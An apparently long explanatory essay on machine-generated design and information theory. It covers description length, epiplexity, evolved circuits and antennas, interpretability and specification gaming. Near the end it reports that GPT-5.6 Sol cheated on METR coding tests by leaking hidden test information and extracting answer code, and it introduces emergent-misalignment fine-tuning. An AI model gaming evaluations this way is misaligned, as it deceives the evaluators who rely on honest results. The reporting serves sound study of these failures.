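Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. Commenting later on Wiener's work in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel acknowledged that computers were taking over many tasks that people had thought were theirs,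 but he still called Wiener's concern an "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel was right that everything the program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played, and Wiener was right that the programmer did not know what would follow. Samuel had put in a procedure for finding good weights, but not the weights the program used to beat him. Whether those weights count as "put in" depends on whether the phrase covers everything somebody could in principle derive or only what somebody actually knew.

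### The mathematics of what went in

Mathematicians have a way to make the first of those readings exact. One can write any file, picture or set of weights as a string x of zeros and ones. The description length of x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two.

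A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string has a very short description. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The chance that a random string has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is less than 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Now suppose that a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Then

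K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither f nor x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that produces f and the shortest that produces x, join them together, and add a fixed instruction to run f on x. The result is a program that prints f(x), and the shortest program that prints f(x) cannot be longer than this one.

In this sense Samuel's claim is a theorem. But the behaviour depends on the inputs as well as the program, and the programmer may not have written or even seen those inputs.

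The same formula helps with a puzzle that von Neumann raised in his lecture. A machine that builds another machine must apparently contain a complete description of it, plus equipment to carry out that description, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than its parent. But he pointed out that evolution has, over long periods, produced more complex organisms from simpler ones. If complexity means description length, the expectation is wrong because it leaves out two inputs to a line of organisms, which are chance mutations and the information about its surroundings that it gains through selection.

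### A worked example

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest language model on 29 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives the size of the model as about one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that each takes up 16 bits, a common format, and that the training code comes to 10 megabytes, which is only a guess at the order of magnitude. Then:

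```
weights:        1,000,000,000,000 × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits = 2 terabytes
training code:  10 megabytes                = 80 million bits
ratio:          200,000 to 1
```

Training is a program that turns data and random choices into weights, so the formula becomes

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random choices) + c.

If the description length of the weights were close to 16 trillion bits, the code could account for at most one in 200,000 of those bits. The rest would have to come from the data and the random choices.

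The random choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, probably add very little information. A computer normally generates them from a short "seed", and anyone with the seed and the generator can reproduce them all. Only physical accidents add much more, such as processors finishing in a slightly different order each time and so rounding their sums differently.

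The remaining input is the training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at about four characters each, would take in some 40 terabytes of text. The designers did not write most of that text, and very little of it consists of orders in Lovelace's sense.

The 2 terabytes are only an upper limit on the description length, which could be far shorter. Before training, with every weight set by a random-number generator, the same network would also occupy 2 terabytes, but a short program and a seed would reproduce it exactly. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that storing the weights directly can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially when a large model has learned from relatively little data. They prefer to describe the training that produced the weights.

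One of Finzi and colleagues' estimates needs only the record of the loss, the model's prediction error. For each training example, the method subtracts the finished network's loss from the loss when the network first processed that example, then adds up the differences. On a graph of the loss, the total is the area between the curve and its final level. Random data give a total near zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data also give a small total because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. A large total requires a long and substantial improvement. Finzi and colleagues describe this method as a useful heuristic without a rigorous guarantee, and their more rigorous alternative typically gives figures several times smaller.

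Mistral also supplies a compressed version of its model, according to news.at. If that version behaves almost like the original, many of the original bits have little effect on the behaviour.

The ratio of 200,000 to 1 is therefore also an upper limit. The data must still have supplied a lot of information, because a language model can reproduce many facts, names and phrases that are not in its training code.

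### Why computing time matters

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without outside data. It started from the rules, with no human games, and played against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, and anyone with the code, the settings and the seed could in principle regenerate the final weights exactly, so the description length of those weights is small. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and the program plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues think it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero had learned little or nothing.

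The problem with description length is that it leaves out computing time. K, the length of the shortest program for a string, is the same whether that program runs for a second or for longer than the age of the universe. AlphaZero's self-play took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Someone with only the code must repeat that computation to get the strong chess player that the finished weights provide immediately. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained its model on 3,800 graphics processors, and K leaves out their work too. Measuring by K therefore repeats the fallacy Turing described, which is to treat the consequences of a fact as available without further work.

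The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure in 1988 that does count time. As Finzi and colleagues summarise it, the logical depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. One way to write this is

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where time(p) is the number of steps p takes and s is a small allowance, so that a program may be slightly longer than the shortest. The allowance prevents a program from saving time by simply containing the answer. A string of alternating digits is shallow because its short program is also quick. A string of coin tosses is shallow as well, since its shortest program does little more than print a stored copy. A deep string has a short description that takes a very long time to unfold. The weights of AlphaZero look like a good candidate, although nobody has shown that no equally short program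 could produce them faster.

Logical depth measures the work that went into an object, but not how much someone with limited time could learn from it. Finzi and colleagues introduced "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity, to measure the latter.

Suppose that an observer wants to describe some data X and can afford T steps of computation. The observer picks a program P that assigns a probability to every possible outcome within that time. The full description then has two parts: the program itself, which captures the regularities, and the additional bits that say which of the possible outcomes occurred. Let P* be the program that makes the total as short as possible. In other words, it minimises

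|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the data. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "every outcome is equally likely" is a very short program. Alternating digits are low in both. A good cryptographic generator expands a short seed into a long string, so the string has a short description. But to any observer with a realistic amount of time who lacks the seed, it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, exactly like coin tosses. (The proof assumes, as most cryptographers do, that such generators exist.)

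### Structure that nobody wrote into the rule

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule can be specified with eight bits, and there are 256 rules. The researchers ran rules 15, 30 and 54 on rows of 64 cells for 48 steps from random starting states, then trained networks of the kind behind language models to predict the last row from the first.

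Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the networks soon predicted perfectly. Rule 30 produces apparent noise, and the networks made no progress in predicting it. Their predictions for rule 54 kept improving slowly with more computing, and its estimated epiplexity was high, meaning that its output contained a great deal of structure to learn. All three rules have the same length and took the same effort to run, so a designer who knew only a rule's length could not have predicted which kind of output it would produce.

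A second experiment on rule 54 compared two types of network. The first had to predict the last row directly. It could not apply the rule enough times in one step, so it had to learn about gliders and their collisions, none of which appears in the rule's eight bits. The more computing it had, the more of this it learned. The second type could write out the intermediate rows. It did worse than the first with little computing, but beyond a certain amount it suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned the rule and was applying it.

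Knowledge of gliders was therefore a substitute for computing power. An observer who has enough computing power to apply the rule at every step needs only the rule, but otherwise needs a longer program that runs faster. This is compatible with the view of Krakauer and colleagues, who look for emergence in a shorter description, because the two views use different comparisons. Knowledge of gliders takes more words than the rule, but far fewer than a cell-by-cell record of what happens.

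A trained model can also contain a method that the process generating its data did not use. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each other one. They showed a network part of the table and hid the rest. The generator only looked up probabilities and drew symbols, but to predict well, the network had to estimate the hidden entries from the sequence so far. Its final loss indicated that it had learned both to do this and to use the visible entries. Training puts a model in the position of a reader who has to work out the murderer from the clues, whereas the novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant them.

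These results answer Lovelace more exactly than Turing and Wiener did, but they are quite limited. The experiments used small artificial worlds, and the measurements depend on how well the researchers trained their networks. The theorem that data with unlimited epiplexity exist guarantees only very slow growth, proportional to the logarithm of the data's size. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has picked up, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task.

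The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, though presumably the learner also needs enough time to run it. The network that had to jump to the last row could not have made much use of the eight bits that specify rule 54.

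### Whether anything is its own shortest description

A large system could be the shortest description of itself, as von Neumann suspected of the visual brain. Most long strings are, or very nearly. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any system of axioms there is a number L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's description length is greater than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while the weights of a large language model run to trillions of bits. So nobody could prove in this way that such a model has no substantially shorter description, although finding one would refute the claim.

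For many impressive systems, the claim that their behaviour has no short description is already refuted. AlphaZero's own code is a short description of its behaviour, and any Game of Life pattern that grew from a small start can be described by that start and the game's rules. Finzi and colleagues consider it possible that much simpler programs could account for natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics, though the computing required is probably out of reach for any observer in the physical world. Such a description of the visual brain might be shorter than a list of its connections, but it would be useless without that computing power.

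Taken literally, the claim that no shorter description exists is false for some emergent systems and cannot be proved for the large ones. It is much more plausible that some systems have no shorter description that anyone could use with the computing power they have. This weaker claim is close to what von Neumann meant by the "only practical" way to define visual analogy. It can stop being true, as it did for the networks that had enough computing power to apply rule 54 step by step.

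Designers did not write the mechanism down. Samuel did not choose the weights his program used to beat him, and nobody at Mistral chose a trillion numbers. As far as anyone can tell, designers also could not, in practice, have written down the mechanism of a present language model. Typing a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the larger obstacle is that nobody would know which numbers to type. This limit depends on what experts know, and no theorem makes it permanent. An expert who worked out how such a network does its job might then be able to write a much smaller program that does the same.

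## Working designs that experts could not explain

The claim that no expert could explain a design is much harder to support than the claim that none has, because it covers every future expert. An explanation is roughly a description short enough for a person to use, and Chaitin's theorem rules out the most obvious way of proving that a large object has no short description. The main evidence is therefore that attempts to explain the design have failed, which is weak evidence if nobody tried very hard.

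An expert may also be able to account for every step a machine takes without knowing why the steps add up to the result. A sorting network shows the difference on a small scale. It is a fixed list of comparisons between numbered lines, each holding one number. Every comparison looks at two lines and swaps their numbers if the larger one is on the lower-numbered line. Here is a network that sorts four numbers with five comparisons, starting from 3, 1, 4, 2:

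```
start            3 1 4 2
lines 1 and 2    1 3 4 2
lines 3 and 4    1 3 2 4
lines 1 and 3    1 3 2 4
lines 2 and 4    1 3 2 4
lines 2 and 3    1 2 3 4
```

The trace shows every step for this input. Repeating it for all 24 possible orders would prove that the network always works, but would not explain why. It works because the first two comparisons sort each pair, the third moves the smallest number to line 1, the fourth moves the largest to line 4, and the last puts the remaining two in order. Anyone who understands this can see what would go wrong if a comparison were missing.

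### Sorting networks that evolved against parasites

Short sorting networks are useful in switching circuits as well as in software, and the network for 16 numbers has a history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found one with 65 comparisons and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others beat it three times within seven years. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, set his evolved networks beside theirs:

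| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolved without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, evolved with parasites | 61 |

Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network by the share of test cases it sorted correctly, and bred only the better half of each generation. These runs usually got stuck on a few fairly good networks, and most of the test cases soon became useless because nearly every surviving network could sort them. In the improved version, each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases that scored a point for every case the network at its location failed. Easy tests died out, so each network needed only a few tests per generation.

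The programs in Hillis's 1990 experiment had a considerable head start, although the popular account in *Out of Control* describes them as starting from random sequences of instructions. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave those to every member of the first population and randomised only the rest. His encoding also could not produce a list of fewer than 60 comparisons, so evolution could have equalled Green's record but not broken it. The result was still impressive, since it beat three of the four human designs, but it came from both human knowledge and selection.

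The 1990 paper is about the efficiency of the search and does not claim that the networks could not be explained. Hillis said later that he could not explain his evolved sorting programs. When he repeated this to Web of Stories, he added that he could see every line of their code, but he did not say how long he or anyone else had tried to explain them.

The network could be fully verified even though experts could not explain it. Sixteen different numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders, but it is enough to test the 65,536 inputs that consist only of zeros and ones. If a network left a larger number b in front of a smaller one, its input could be converted to zeros and ones by replacing every number that is at least b with 1 and every smaller number with 0. This never reverses which of two numbers is larger, so the network would do the same to the zeros and ones and leave a 1 in front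 of a 0. Any fault must therefore appear in the short test. Few other tasks have such a convenient test.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Selection can also work directly on physical objects. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections can be reset by software. He wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts when it received one of two tones, 1 or 10 kilohertz, and zero volts when it received the other. He allowed no clock or external timing components, either of which would have made the task easy. A cell passes on a signal within 5 billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

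Thompson used 100 of the chip's cells, in a 10 by 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits described how to configure them, which gives about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. He began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated the score

F = (1/10) · | k₁ · Σ₁ i − k₂ · Σ₁₀ i |.

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst. Σ₁ sums it over the five bursts of the 1-kilohertz tone, and Σ₁₀ over the five bursts of the 10-kilohertz tone. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The score measures how different the outputs for the two tones are and includes nothing about how the circuit should be built.

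The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look utterly absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

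Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, held its output constant and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the output constant. For some cells the effect was so slight that Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to notice it. In the end, 32 cells had not been held constant. Some of them had no path of connections to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. One had an output connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

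The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the frequencies at which the output changed rose or fell. When he loaded the circuit onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

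Thompson explained why a human designer would not have produced such a circuit. Designers work with separate parts, as Hillis had complained, and restrict how the parts can affect one another. Otherwise they would have to solve equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon at every stage. Selection does not need these restrictions, because it tests the real chip and keeps whatever works. But the restrictions also normally allow an engineer to tell what a part does.

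He later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell, and they worked out much of its mechanism. The output changed only when the input wave dropped from high to low, and the circuit responded correctly even to a single pulse. It was therefore measuring how long the input stayed high, which is 500 millionths of a second for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. They then drew the cells as ordinary logic gates. The diagram implied that a high input would force most of the circuit into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second and hold it there, and measurements agreed. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the output reflected how long the pulse had lasted, although the circuit had apparently been inactive during the pulse.

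The researchers suspected that pulses too brief for their instruments to show were still circulating in the circuit, but a detector they built on the chip found none. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, and so did a copy made from separate components. They also traced the circuit's evolution back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. In the final circuit, one group of cells begins to oscillate in a similar way when the input drops, and the remaining cells turn the first moments of that oscillation into a steady output. This depends on precise delays in the signals between the groups. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of those signals and fine-tune the delays.

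Thompson and Layzell still could not explain how the chip retains a trace of the pulse's length while all its circuitry is at rest. They guessed that an unintended store of electric charge slowly filled or emptied during the pulse, but could not confirm it. Xilinx, the manufacturer, discontinued that family of chips soon afterwards, which made such experiments hard to continue.

By the end of the analysis, only one physical effect in the circuit remained unexplained, though the case is often told as if the whole circuit were a mystery. The partial explanation was also useful for judging whether the circuit was reliable. A circuit with feedback loops can in principle work well for a long time and then suddenly fail, and a selection process that tests it for a few seconds cannot detect this. Without knowing where the trace of the pulse was stored, Thompson and Layzell could establish that such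 a failure was very unlikely, because every high input returns this circuit's logic to the same fixed state.

Other puzzles of this kind have turned out to have simple, complete explanations. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another evolved circuit, which was supposed to generate a signal of a certain frequency. Layzell found that it had no feedback loops to produce one. It was working as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the measuring instrument.

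### A spacecraft antenna and radio chips

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three small satellites to measure the Earth's magnetic surroundings. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* describes an unusually difficult combination of requirements for their antenna, which had to send a strong signal over a wide range of directions and work over a wide range of frequencies. Hornby, Globus and colleagues argue that designing antennas by hand is slow and takes a lot of expertise, so they had computers search for designs.

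The engineers chose bent wire for the antenna and left its shape to selection. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms. One represented a design as a branching set of instructions for constructing the antenna, and the other as a list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed one. Then the planned orbit changed, which changed the requirements. The engineers changed little except how they scored designs. According to Tech Briefs, within a month they had two new designs and had built and tested prototypes. One of the new designs flew when the satellites were launched on 22 March 2006, and its developers believed that the antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

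Known physics accounts for how this antenna works, though people often cite it as a design that nobody understands. The signal in any direction is the sum of the contributions from every short piece of wire, and a simulator can calculate them all. But there is no explanation for why this particular set of bends gives such a wide beam. Each bend affects the current in the rest of the wire, so no bend has a separate function. The engineers could manage without an explanation because they could simulate any shape and then measure the real antenna. When the requirements changed, they could run the search again without knowing which bend to alter.

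Radio chips are a more recent example. They send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, and engineers have long regarded designing them as a craft that takes years to learn. Much of such a chip consists of metal shapes that guide and combine signals. Engineers describe what a shape does with scattering parameters. If aⱼ is the wave that enters at connection j and bᵢ the wave that leaves at connection i, then

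bᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ aⱼ,

and each number Sᵢⱼ says how strong the wave is when it comes out at i and how far its phase has shifted. As *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains, a designer normally starts with a familiar arrangement of parts and adjusts it until these numbers are right. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts from the desired numbers and has a computer look for a shape that produces them.

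In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small squares, each of which can be metal or empty, so that almost any outline is possible. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares would allow 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷. Because a full electromagnetic simulation of one layout is slow, they train a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a layout will behave. A search program can then use those quick predictions to compare many layouts.

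Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises a 2026 article by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. That is the developers' own assessment. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also told ZME Science that the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct, so they evidently understand something about the designs.

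The claim that humans cannot understand these chips therefore seems too strong. As with the antenna, engineers can use known equations to predict what each layout will do, and they can measure the finished chip. But they have no explanation that gives each part of the pattern a function. This may be partly a matter of choice. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on the same kind of design, cites recent work by Sengupta's group with the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive" in its title. If designers really can choose the style, they could produce a conventional and a strange-looking chip for the same task and measure how much performance they lose with the conventional one, which is easier to follow.

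### Every step known, the whole unexplained

Unlike Thompson's chip, a trained neural network has no hidden physical effects, and anyone with its weights can list every multiplication and addition behind an answer. In an essay excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argue that knowing the steps is not enough to understand the result. Programmers understand each step because they wrote the program, but the machine takes billions of steps, and the resulting chess move or film recommendation is not evident from the program's architecture.

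The argument is sound as far as it goes. The steps of the four-number sorting network also do not show why it works, but one short paragraph was enough to explain it. Nobody can read a trace of billions of steps, so any explanation has to leave out almost everything, and somebody has to discover what can safely be left out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan did not claim that this is impossible. They noted a growing interest in algorithms that their makers can understand, and suggested that people might manage without a step-by-step account if they learned when to trust a machine. They worried that people would not notice when a machine had started to receive problems it handles badly, because machines that drive and recommend as people do also seem to think like people.

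Hillis gave a biological parallel in the Web of Stories interview. Biologists know all of the few hundred nerve cells in the roundworm *C. elegans* and how they connect, yet nobody can really explain how they produce the worm's behaviour. He concluded that a complete map of the human brain would not be enough to explain the brain. But a map of the worm's connections does not give the strength of each one, whereas researchers can read every weight in an artificial network exactly. They can also change any weight and rerun the network on the same input to compare the results, as often as they like. Thompson and Layzell could not do that with their circuit, because their probes sometimes stopped it from working.

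Interpretability research uses this access to look for the mechanisms inside trained networks. In small cases it can succeed almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. They found that it treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and combines two numbers with the school formula

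cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The network uses only a few values of w. Its answers became wrong when the researchers removed the signals for those values, but not when they removed signals for other values. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. Its design was opaque until the analysis, which let people write down its method in a few lines.

Large language models are much harder to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to stand in for part of the model. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features contributed to the next word and through which other features. They then tested this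 account by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

For example, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. The trace also showed a more direct association between Dallas and Austin operating in parallel, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

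In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One set of features computed the approximate size of the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one. A model's description of its own method therefore cannot replace an analysis of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The second network reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the traces for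 a prompt of only tens of words.

### Whether explanation catches up

Researchers explained a tiny network almost completely, a circuit of 32 cells except for one effect, and a commercial language model for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results are poor evidence that larger systems are harder to explain, because the cases involve different tasks and received very different amounts of effort. Nobody had an urgent reason to explain a sorting network with 61 comparisons, because 65,536 tests had already shown whether it worked. Thompson's circuit is the only one of the evolved designs here with a detailed record of experts trying hard to explain it and partly failing.

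Opacity may be temporary for any given system even if explanation falls further behind as systems grow. With enough time, experts might explain nearly all the behaviour of a system of any fixed size. The share they can explain for the largest systems in use could still decline, because those systems keep getting larger. Experts might then eventually explain every model, but only after people had stopped using it. This resembles Wiener's warning that people may not understand a machine until long after it has finished its task. The stronger claim, that some designs are beyond explanation, would mean that for some fixed size, the share experts can explain stops rising before it reaches the whole, however hard people try.

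In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei described a race between efforts to understand AI models and the models' growing power. He set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Even if the company succeeds, it may still be unable to explain how the models work, because people can detect a fault in a machine without understanding the rest of it.

Researchers could measure E much better. They would need to draw prompts at random, spend the same number of hours on each model, and accept an explanation only if it correctly predicted what the model would do with new inputs and after specified changes to its features. Repeating this every year on old and new models would show whether a fixed model becomes better understood over time and whether each year's newest models are harder to explain. If small, old networks stayed largely unexplained after decades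 of serious work, the case for permanent opacity would be much stronger.

They would also have to record how long the explanations are. Software may come to do most of the tracing, and its account of a large model could be complete and correct but run to millions of pages. Each page might be clear, but a person who wanted to know why the model gave a particular answer would still need someone to find a shorter version.

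## Whether selection produces useful behaviour

People can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce one. Anyone can check that a list of names is in alphabetical order by comparing each name with the next, without knowing any sorting methods. Hillis wanted to evolve commercial software because it would solve problems that "we don't know how to solve, but merely know how to state". Once a computer can score a result, a selection process can improve it, and nobody has to understand the intermediate steps or the final design. Thompson's tone circuit and NASA's antenna both came about this way.

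The argument is strong for problems that are easy to state, but Hillis's "merely" is misleading for the aeroplane. Scoring software only by how long it keeps a plane in the air doesn't fully state the problem, because the software must also leave enough fuel to land, avoid subjecting passengers to violent turns, and stay clear of other planes.

### Kauffman's answer

When a student asked Stuart Kauffman how to keep an evolving system from creating something unwanted, he replied, "You can't." To see why he was right, let m stand for everything about a variant's behaviour that the tests measure, and u for everything else. The score is a function S(m), so two variants with the same m get the same score, however much they differ in u. Selection therefore leaves u to chance if it has no effect on m, and favours an unwanted u if it makes a high score easier to reach.

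Designers can add penalties to the score, which moves items from u to m, but they can never cover everything because they can penalise only what somebody has imagined. Whether an action is acceptable also depends on the situation. Pushing a plane's nose down is the right way to recover from a stall, but it is fatal just above the runway. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a flight allow more than a billion combinations. A blanket rule such as "do nothing harmful" would cover them all, but somebody or something would have to judge what is harmful, and the score would then measure only what that judge notices.

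Experts also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolved lens system that was twice as good as two designs researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Specification gaming is scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one case, the task was sorting, as in Hillis's early experiments. The score was the number of tests a repaired sorting program passed, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. The researchers got a program that passed without sorting anything. It always returned an empty list, which contains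 nothing out of order. Hillis's sorting networks could not have failed this way, because they can swap numbers but not delete them.

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but also a few motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

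The case closest to Hillis's proposal is Robert Feldt's 1997 work on aircraft. He wanted software to control the brakes on a cable that stops planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but almost at once he had solutions with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They braked with a force too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

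Hillis's parasites might not have caught this fault, because adversaries can expose a program's weaknesses only if those weaknesses affect its score. The parasites could have supplied heavier planes or worse approaches, but the same simulator would have calculated the outcome and returned zero force whenever the number overflowed.

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and published 32 of the roughly 90 they received, so their collection cannot show how often selection goes wrong. But they think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

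### When a test result depends on how cheating counts

The same problem affects measurements of current AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what such models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

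METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

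| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects the model's skill at finding loopholes more than at completing long tasks. OpenAI reviewed and approved the text before METR published it, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

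METR does not attribute the cheating to a particular cause, but notes that a task's wording can affect how often it happens. Training is a plausible cause. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, code that passes by exploiting a loophole earns the same reward as code that works.

### Emergent misalignment

In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour itself raises the score. A model can also do exactly what its trainers reward and acquire bad habits elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

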